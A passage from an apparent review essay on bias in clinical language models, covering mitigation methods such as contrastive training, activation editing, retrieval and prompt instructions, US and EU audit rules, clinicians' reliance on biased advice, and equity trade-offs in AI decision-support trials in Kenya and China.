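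Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that an answer closer to the teacher's isn't always fairer. If the teacher's answer is wrong, the small model learns to give the same wrong answer to everybody. The study's bias tests used only cases in which race and sex should make no difference, so a model that ignores a patient's sex even when it matters could pass every test.

Demir and colleagues took more care over this, building about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and marking whether the difference should affect the answer. Their most successful method rewrites the man's answer to refer to a woman, then has the reward model score both that version and the woman's actual answer under her prompt. Training narrows the gap between the two scores. In a further test, answers that should take race or gender into account kept their quality. But all four methods they tried only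 slowed the growth of bias. The prompts also covered general requests rather than clinical decisions, and other language models judged the written answers.

One of the four methods did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but still inserted remarks about the person's race or gender into longer answers. A hospital that audits a model only with such tests could therefore miss bias in the letters and care plans the model writes.

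EquityGuard uses contrastive training, which changes how close together a model places different texts in its internal representation. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, gave the model three versions of each question. In one example, the "anchor" describes a 40-year-old with diabetes, the "positive" adds that the patient is African American, and the "negative" adds that the patient is African American and has a low income. Training reduces

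max(0, m + d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative)),

where d is the distance between two versions and m is a margin, here 1. This pulls the African American patient towards the neutral one, as intended. But it also pushes the low-income patient away, although the illness and the right treatment are the same.

The results were mixed, as that formula would suggest. Ji and colleagues tested how well Llama 3 8B matched patients with clinical trials, using a ranking score with a maximum of 100%. EquityGuard narrowed the spread between racial groups from 4.9 points to 0.7. The score for low-income patients rose from 81.3% to 89.8%, but the score for disabled patients fell from 79.1% to 59.9%. With another model, Mistral, the score for low-income patients fell from 73.4% to 56.7%. On medical exam questions, Llama's average error rate dropped slightly, from 21.2% to 19.8%. Artsi and colleagues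 report that EquityGuard narrowed the gaps "without sacrificing overall accuracy", but that description leaves out the loss for disabled patients.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) presents a method for training models that read medical images so that they keep less demographic information in their internal representations. It reports better results than earlier methods on scores that combine accuracy with equity, for chest X-ray reports and questions about skin images.

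### Editing a model's activations

Researchers who can find how a model's activations represent a patient's race can try switching that representation off. Ahsan and Wallace did this with the Gemma 2 feature that responds to both "African American" and cocaine use. They asked the models to invent patients, then compared switching off the feature with telling the models to avoid stereotypes.

| Condition | Black patients, no change | With the instruction | With the feature off |
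|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The edit had almost no effect on more realistic tasks, in which the models used hospital summaries to assess a patient's risk of each condition or whether to give pain relief. Switching off seven to nine race-related features changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, making the model much more likely to answer "yes" for White patients.

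Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is mixed with medical concepts in realistic notes, so no small set of features contains all the information about race. If so, removing more features could also remove medical knowledge. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found individual neurons linked to race in clinical text, but didn't test whether they affect diagnosis or treatment. Editing also requires access to the model's internals, which hospitals that use a commercial service don't have.

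### Retrieving local guidelines

Retrieval is the most promising remedy for the Western-centric default and for outdated race-based formulas. If a hospital's system looks up the current kidney guideline before answering, the hospital can correct the advice by replacing one document, without retraining the model. A system for a clinic in Kenya could search Kenya's national guidelines first.

Han and colleagues propose an international database of guidelines for this purpose, with regular updates perhaps funded by commercial licences, but they didn't test the idea. The system needs the patient's location and, as OpenEvidence's missed malaria case showed, a rule that gives local guidelines priority. It will also repeat any flaws in those guidelines, including limits that exist only because a country can't afford better treatment.

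### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction takes almost no effort to add and works with any model. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested one on six leading models in November and December 2025. They wrote two epilepsy cases, each with a rich and a poor version of the patient. In the diagnosis case, the rich patient was a male banker from Texas, and the poor patient was an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. Both had had three attacks of collapse and shaking, with normal brain scans and brain-wave recordings. In the treatment case, the patient had had a seizure despite taking medication.

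The right answers were epilepsy and a change of medication. The researchers gave each model each version ten times, with and without an instruction to imagine the irrelevant facts were different and answer without them. This produced 480 responses. The table shows the percentage of right answers for the rich patient, then for the poor one.

| Model | Diagnosis | Diagnosis with instruction | Treatment | Treatment with instruction |
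|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 70 / 0 | 80 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 / 30 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 70 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 / 0 | 10 / 20 | 10 / 30 | 30 / 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 20 / 0 |
| All six | 58 / 13 | 68 / 42 | 63 / 38 | 67 / 58 |

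Overall, the instruction reduced the gap from 45 to 27 percentage points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment. Nearly all of the improvement in diagnosis came from Gemini and GPT-5.2. Across the other four models, the average diagnosis gap fell from 42.5 points to 40. Sonnet's treatment gap narrowed from 80 points to 10, but partly because it gave the rich patient worse advice.

The rich and poor patients also differed in sex and country of origin, so the study can't show that wealth caused the gaps. Sex may be a real clue in the diagnosis case. Functional seizures, which look like epilepsy but don't come from abnormal electrical activity in the brain, are more common in women. A model that suggested them for the woman may have been using this fact, even if it gave it too much weight. The figures for individual models are rough because the study had only two cases and ten runs of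 each version. Bhansali and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

*EQUITRIAGE*, a much larger test, found that telling a model to be fair can make it more biased. The instruction reduced Gemini 3 Flash's tilt against women without making the model less accurate, and it hardly changed DeepSeek's tilt. GPT-4.1 Nano had treated men and women almost alike, but the instruction raised its flip rate from 9.9% to 38.1%. By the reported ratio, it then rated the man as less urgent about four percentage points more often than the woman, a tilt roughly as large as DeepSeek's original one but in the opposite direction.

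Asking the models to reason step by step gave worse results. All five models' ratings matched the nurses' less closely, and four models changed their ratings more often when the patient's sex changed. Gemini put 93% of patients in the most urgent category, which would make triage pointless. These results may not apply to newer models, many of which reason by default, because the models tested are older and mostly small. But a hospital should still treat any new instruction as a new version of the product and audit it again.

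### Why deleting race is a weak remedy

Deleting race from the record before a model reads it often doesn't hide it, because models can often work out race from the rest of the record. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes on almost 58,000 patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. They trained simple models to guess whether each patient was Black or White. Given one patient of each race, the best model could tell which was which 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York. The 42 physicians who tried the same task couldn't do it reliably.

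Some of the clues to patients' race were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others came from how nurses wrote. References to bruising and redness pointed to White patients, probably because these signs are harder to see on dark skin. The word "difficult" pointed to Black patients in Boston. When the researchers added to one Black patient's note that the family was "loving and caring", a model changed its prediction to White. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes still reproduced biased treatment decisions.

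A hospital can't reliably hide patients' race from a model by giving it summaries instead of full notes. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) found that software could guess patients' race better than chance from summaries written by language models, although the summaries rarely mentioned it. This finding doesn't prove that models use race, but deleting mentions of race doesn't ensure that they ignore it, and it leaves errors such as understated pain scores in place.

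Deleting demographic details also makes bias harder to find. In *EQUITRIAGE*, removing the name, age and sex left nothing to compare, so the bias against women disappeared from the results. Real notes about women could still differ from those about men in ways this test didn't measure. After the removal, Gemini agreed slightly less with the nurses and Nemotron much less, probably in part because age matters in triage.

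Some care depends on knowing a patient's race, as with carbamazepine testing and the transplant waiting-time credit. A hospital also needs this information to check whether its model misses more emergencies in one group than in another. It is better to keep race in the record, withhold it from the model where it has no bearing on the task, and use it afterwards to compare results.

### Who has to test

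No major rule in the United States or the European Union plainly requires anyone to audit a general-purpose model's medical recommendations for bias. Several rules come close, but governments have been revising some of them since late 2025, so the dates below may have changed and are worth checking against the current text.

| Rule or standard | Whom it binds | Does it require an audit of a language model's recommendations? |
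|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule (US) | Health providers and insurers with federal funding | No, only reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination |
| Record-software rule (US) | Developers of certified health-record software | No, only disclosure about the tools they supply |
| FDA device rules (US) | Makers of software that counts as a medical device | Not for exempt software; reviewers can ask for results by group for the rest |
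| AI Act (EU) | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Partly: providers must check their data for bias and test the system, but can choose the method |
| STANDING Together | Nobody | No, it covers datasets |
| WHO guidance and FUTURE-AI | Nobody | They recommend one |

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include language models. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar factors as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule is easier to apply to a kidney equation than to a language model, which has no fixed list of inputs and processes notes where race may appear anywhere. Bias from indirect cues usually takes the form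 of disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. Enforcement may also be weak, because an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including how they assessed its fairness. The rule sets no minimum standard for fairness, and it doesn't cover a chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser. In December 2025, the office responsible for the rule proposed withdrawing these requirements as part of a wider programme of deregulation. If the withdrawal takes effect, hospitals will have to ask for the information in their contracts.

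The FDA reviews medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software if it is for health professionals and they can check the basis of each recommendation themselves. In January 2026, the agency revised its guidance to loosen the criteria for which products need review. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, but a general chatbot may not count as a device if its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment. Artsi and colleagues warned in 2025 that tools which suggest diagnoses or treatments may legally be devices, but that regulators have no clear process for validating them and few of these tools have enough evidence for approval.

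The EU's AI Act sets the strictest duties. It treats emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with medical software that needs an outside safety assessment under EU device law. Providers of these systems must use data that adequately represent the intended patients and setting, look for biases that could harm people, and take steps to correct them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for triage and August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as publishing a summary of their training content, but none specifically covers medical bias.

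Voluntary standards go further. STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published 29 recommendations in 2024. It recommends that dataset makers describe who is in the data, who is missing and how they assigned people to groups, and that dataset users report how the gaps might affect patients. WHO's guidance on large models recommends that independent auditors examine widely used models after release and publish the results by characteristics such as age, race and disability. According to Artsi and colleagues, it also calls for continuous monitoring and a way to withdraw a faulty model. FUTURE-AI, a set of 30 recommendations from more than 100 experts, calls for bias audits before clinical use.

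### Objections to a duty to test

Developers object that they can't foresee every use of a general model, that testing each new version is expensive, and that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. The first objection is reasonable, because a hospital's instructions and documents can change the results completely. The other two are weaker. Young and Matthews's pain audit showed that running the tests is cheap, and developers could share the work of writing good cases. They can also publish error rates for each group without revealing how they trained their models.

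The best argument against a mandatory audit is that nobody has agreed on the right test. A law that set a maximum flip rate would penalize random variation and reward models that ignore race and sex even when they matter. It would also give developers a reason to train for the test, and the gains could fail to carry over to other kinds of answers. The matched-pair method, for example, did well on forced choices but not in longer answers.

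Equity advocates object that the American rules put most of the responsibility on hospitals, which can't inspect the training data and often lack the staff to run an audit. A small rural clinic will have more trouble than a large teaching hospital, although its patients may be at greater risk. "Reasonable efforts" is also vague enough that a hospital could claim to comply without testing anything. People who use a chatbot at home have no hospital to test it for them.

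A sensible rule would divide testing between developers and hospitals. Developers that promote a model for health questions would test each major version on shared cases and publish the emergencies it missed and the size and direction of differences between groups. Hospitals would repeat a smaller test with their own settings and check the results against what happened to their patients. Regulators could require these tests first and set a pass mark when there is better evidence about which gaps injure people.

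## Whether biased outputs make inequities worse

Audits measure a model's answers, but inequity concerns the care people actually get. A biased model does no damage if doctors overrule it every time, and it could even reduce inequity if the doctors are more biased than the model. The argument that clinical language models perpetuate inequity is a chain of four claims:

1. Models give some groups worse advice than their clinical needs justify.
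2. Clinicians and patients act on that advice.
3. The resulting gap in care is larger than it would have been without the model.
4. The unequal care enters new records and texts, and later models learn from them.

Saying that a model perpetuates inequities is a weaker claim than saying it worsens them. A model that exactly copied today's unequal care would perpetuate the gap in care between groups without widening it. A model could also widen that gap even if no later model were trained on the resulting data.

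There is good evidence that some models give some groups worse advice. DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to rate women with chest pain as less urgent than men, and Philip Jarrett's team found that calling someone a frequent visitor could make models less likely to prioritise the sicker patient. But newer models rated pain almost equally across races in simple cases, and several triage audits found differences that favoured minority patients. Whether biased outputs make inequities worse may therefore depend on the model and the task.

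Suppose clinicians follow a model in a share f of decisions, equally often for every group, and otherwise decide as they did before. Then

new gap = (1 − f) × clinicians' gap + f × model's gap.

A biased model can still narrow the gap in how doctors treat different groups of patients, and it widens the gap only if it is more biased than the doctors. For example, if doctors' decisions favour White patients by 10 percentage points and the model's advice favours them by 4, following the model half the time reduces the gap to 7 points.

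### Do clinicians act on biased advice?

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or White and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

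Some participants got no AI advice. Others got advice from GPT-2, one version of which the researchers had deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The table compares the clinicians' odds of calling the police, where a ratio above 1 means they did so more often for the group named in the heading.

| Advice | Black compared with White (95% interval) | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned (95% interval) |
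|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) |
| Biased recommendation to call the police | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Biased warning of possible violence | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

In one experiment, clinicians who showed no bias on their own made biased decisions when a biased model recommended an action. Medical training gave little protection, since participants without it responded in much the same way. When the biased model instead gave a warning that left the decision to the clinician, it had no clear effect. But the unbiased model's warnings also seemed to have less influence than its recommendations, so a hospital that switched to warnings might lose some of the benefit of good advice. The experiment used a deliberately large bias, and participants chose between an ambulance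 and the police, which isn't a typical medical decision.

Other experiments used deliberate errors unrelated to the patient's group to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half of them got suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other half's after adjustment. About 70% of participants looked at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

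Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing a retrieval system's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians switched in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the system, but in only 2 of 25 where they didn't. These numbers are small, and physicians who had already changed their minds may have judged the citations more favorably. Still, the result is worrying given the models' Western-centric default, because a system could cite a real American guideline that supports its answer but doesn't suit a Kenyan patient.

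Less experienced clinicians are easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Inexperienced doctors also have the most to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and misleading suggestions removed much of the benefit. Whether the advice suits local patients therefore matters more in places with few specialists.

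Even an unbiased model can leave a gap in place if doctors follow it more often for some patients than for others. Suppose doctors give a drug to 70% of White patients and 60% of Black patients with the same illness, and the model recommends it for 80% of both. If the doctors follow the model for 60% of patients in each group, the rates rise to 76% and 72%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. If they follow it for 80% of White patients but only 40% of Black patients, the rates rise to 78% and 68%, and the gap is still 10 points.

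In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians relied on GPT-4's advice more for some patients than for others. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a White man, and half saw a Black woman with the same script. After the physicians saw GPT-4's advice, their scores rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. They apparently took the advice equally seriously for both patients. But with one case and 25 physicians per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the participants knew that a researcher was watching.

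Patients at home have no clinician to overrule a chatbot unless they go to see one, and many of those in KFF's poll didn't.

### How biased is human triage?

A model should be compared with the care it would change, which is often unequal already. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports a survey in which triage staff, most of them current or former triage nurses, rated the urgency of standardised patients. They rated 18% of White patients as less urgent than they were, compared with 22% of Black patients and 24% of Hispanic patients. These raw differences could easily be due to chance. After adjustment, the odds of a rating that was too low were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic patients as for White patients (95% interval 1.002 to 2.82) and 1.53 times as high for Black patients (0.91 to 2.56). Only the result for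 Hispanic patients is statistically significant, and only just. The estimate for Black patients is so similar that it would be a mistake to conclude that staff treated them fairly.

Lurie Children's *ER Triage for Children's Behavioral Health Too Often Wrong, Shows Bias* (2026) reports that in a study of emergency visits for mental or behavioural health, two-thirds of triage ratings didn't match the care the child then received. PECARN's *Not All Kids Are Triaged Equally* explains that nurses were more likely to underestimate the needs of Black and Hispanic children, and of those from Spanish-speaking families. Because the researchers judged each rating by the care that followed, they would have missed some of the underestimates if staff later gave some of these children too little care as well.

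By comparison, in the preprint of the largest model audit, describing a patient as Black made the models' ratings only slightly more urgent. Some models may well show less racial bias in triage than the nurses they advise, at least when the record is accurate. DeepSeek might be less fair than nurses to women with chest pain. These comparisons are rough because the studies of nurses and models used different patients and different measures. A fair test would give nurses and models the same cases, with the same changes to the patient's identity.

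A model and a group of nurses with the same average bias can affect patients differently. Suppose each nurse independently underestimates how sick a seriously ill patient is 10% of the time. A patient who returns the next day and sees another nurse has a 1% chance of being underestimated both times. If a model instead underestimates the same 10% of patients because of something in their records, it will underestimate them on every visit, at every hospital that uses it. However, a developer can correct a model everywhere at once, which is faster than retraining every triage nurse. The maker of the cost-based risk program began to correct it after researchers showed that it underestimated Black patients' needs.

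### Trials where doctors are scarce

In many places, the alternative to a model's advice is a clinician with little training and nobody to ask. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care.

Penda Health, a private clinic chain in and around Nairobi, gives its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult. It reads their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice based on Kenyan guidelines. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that the study covered nearly 40,000 visits and that OpenAI, whose model runs the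 tool, published the findings with Penda.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

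The tool did improve the clinicians' notes and treatment plans. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The clinicians also followed the advice less closely than one might expect from the laboratory experiments. Of 1,000 red alerts that doctors reviewed, clinicians followed 195 fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The doctors considered only 4.2% of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians in this trial ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

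The trial provides little evidence about inequity. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with sex or age, but they did not report results by income, education, language or ethnic group. Even the comparison by sex was very imprecise. About 2% of patients had a failure, and the margin of error on the difference between men's and women's benefit would be about 1.1 percentage points, more than half the failure rate. The trial also excluded people researchers couldn't contact afterwards by phone, who were probably among the poorest.

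Two Chinese trials reported more results by group, though neither measured health. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that took patients' histories before they saw a specialist at one of two hospitals in western China. The 2,069 participants included many people on low incomes. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone, and were shorter at every level of income and education. Patients generally found their doctors more attentive, but those on high incomes reported no significant difference. This suggests that poorer patients benefited at least as much as richer ones, if a shorter consultation is a benefit. Shorter consultations clearly help the hospital, but patients may not consider it a benefit to get three minutes with a specialist instead of four.

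Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave 2,113 people in 11 provinces a health chatbot, half of them with short video lessons on how to use it. Raters scored each conversation for how well the person understood their own health needs. The lessons raised the average score from 2.34 to 2.95 out of 5, with gains of 0.73 points in cities and 0.53 in the countryside. Older people gained more than younger ones. Li and colleagues write that the lessons narrowed the geographic gap because rural and urban participants reached similar levels. Since rural people gained less, that can only be true if, without the lessons, rural people scored higher than urban people, which is the opposite of the usual gap.

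### Feedback into records and training text

Later models can learn from records of care that an earlier model influenced. At Penda, clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the patient's record. Hospitals that use AI to draft notes produce far more model-written text. Lecturers may also publish model-written teaching cases, in which nearly every patient with rheumatoid arthritis is a woman.

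Tao and colleagues provide evidence that a model can learn poor care from records of it. Before their trial, they fine-tuned a copy of their chatbot on 515 recorded consultations, most of them from low-income regions. On simulated patients, the quality of its diagnoses fell from 4.67 to 2.47 out of 5. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases, failed to suggest needed tests in 39%, and copied the doctors' unfriendly tone. Some of this may reflect the format of the records rather than the care, because doctors don't say everything aloud while examining a patient. The study also showed only the step from human care to a model. In a full feedback loop, a biased model would change care, the changed care would enter the records, and a later model would learn the larger bias.

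That loop is still an inference. Its effect would depend on how many decisions the model influences and on whether it exaggerates the gap in its training data. Let g₀ be the gap when clinicians decide alone, s the share of new records in which they followed the model, and a the factor by which the model enlarges the gap it learned from. After each round of training,

next gap = (1 − s) × g₀ + s × a × current gap.

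Suppose the starting gap g₀ is 10 points and clinicians follow the model half the time (s = 0.5). If the model reproduces the gap it learned from exactly (a = 1), the gap stays at 10. If the model exaggerates the gap by a fifth (a = 1.2), it grows to 11, then 11.6, and levels off at 12.5. If the model shrinks the gap by a fifth (a = 0.8), it settles at about 8.3. The gap grows without levelling off only if s × a is 1 or more, for example if clinicians follow the model half the time and the model doubles the gap it learned from.

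None of the studies described here measures s or a over successive versions of a model. Feedback could also help, since the Penda tool made notes more complete and diagnoses more often appropriate. But more complete notes aren't necessarily fairer, because a drafting tool that faithfully repeats "frequently overuses oxycodone" from an old record would pass doubt about the patient on to the next reader. Huang and colleagues found that a single stigmatising phrase was enough to shift a model's recommendation. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* raises the further concern that people may perpetuate a system's consistent biases themselves. Developers can at least keep model-written text identifiable so they can leave it out of later training.

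### The case that models reduce inequity

People who expect models to narrow inequities compare the models with the care patients get now. Eastern Africa averaged 0.9 general practitioners per 10,000 people between 2018 and 2022, compared with 12.8 in Western Europe, and no training programme will close that gap soon. Many patients who do reach a clinic still get poor care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already used the health system. Better advice could help these people even if it is imperfect.

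It would also be cheap. The Penda tool cost about 4 cents per patient to run, and the clinics spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. If the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, which is the researchers' central estimate, running the model costs about $8 per failure prevented. That leaves out software, training and staff time, and the true effect could be zero.

Li and colleagues also compared their chatbot with ordinary care. Raters gave its diagnoses 4.13 out of 5 when users had taken the lessons, compared with 2.86 for recorded consultations at local clinics. The patients were different, and rating a conversation favours a chatbot that puts everything into words. But if its advice is anywhere near that much better, a modest bias against some groups could still leave every group better off than with ordinary care.

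Critics reply that this could entrench a two-tier system, in which rich patients see a doctor who uses a model and poor patients get only the model. A chatbot can't examine patients, as clinicians did in 39% of the consultations that Li and colleagues recorded. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits Penda's tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. But she heard the abnormal sound through a stethoscope, and a chatbot on the mother's phone would not have had that finding. Poor patients would also be more likely to get advice that doesn't fit local diseases, drugs and languages. Li and colleagues' chatbot handles more than 200 Chinese dialects, yet they warn that its gaps may mostly affect rural people and ethnic minorities.

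The two-tier objection is a prediction about what governments will do. A ministry could count a chatbot as coverage and hire fewer clinicians, but none of these trials tested that. Refusing the chatbot wouldn't add doctors, so the objection is much stronger against a model that replaces staff than against one that helps them. In Tao and colleagues' trial, participating doctors saw about 15% more patients per shift than comparable colleagues. A hospital could use that extra capacity to see people who now go without care, or to employ fewer doctors.

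### When everyone gains and the gap grows

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 seriously ill people, and a health ministry can choose between two tools. Developers built tool A with records from the richer district. They also tested tool B in the poorer district's clinics and language.

| | Right treatment, richer district | Right treatment, poorer district | Gap | Poorer patients' risk of missing out, relative to richer patients' |
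|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 2.0 times |
| Tool A | 92% | 66% | 26 points | 4.3 times |
| Tool B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 2.4 times |

Tool A gets the right treatment to 120 more people in the richer district and 60 more in the poorer one. Nobody is worse off, but the gap has grown by 6 points. An inequity is a disparity that is avoidable and unfair, and tool B shows that the larger gap was avoidable. If the ministry could have had tool B at a reasonable cost, choosing tool A makes inequity worse, even though it helps both districts and people in the poorer one would rather have it than nothing.

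The gap can grow even if the model is unbiased, as when tool A gives equally good advice in both districts but the poorer one lacks the drugs. The remedy then is to supply the drugs. Banning tool A wouldn't help in either case, because it would bring the gap back to 20 points only by taking the right treatment away from 180 people, 60 of them in the poorer district.

Tool B also shows why researchers should publish the rates themselves. It narrows the gap from 20 points to 14 but raises the poorer patients' relative risk of missing out from 2.0 to 2.4, so it could be reported as a success or a failure for equity, depending on the measure used. The trials in Kenya and China didn't report health outcomes by income, so a ministry couldn't tell from them whether it was buying a tool like A or one like B.
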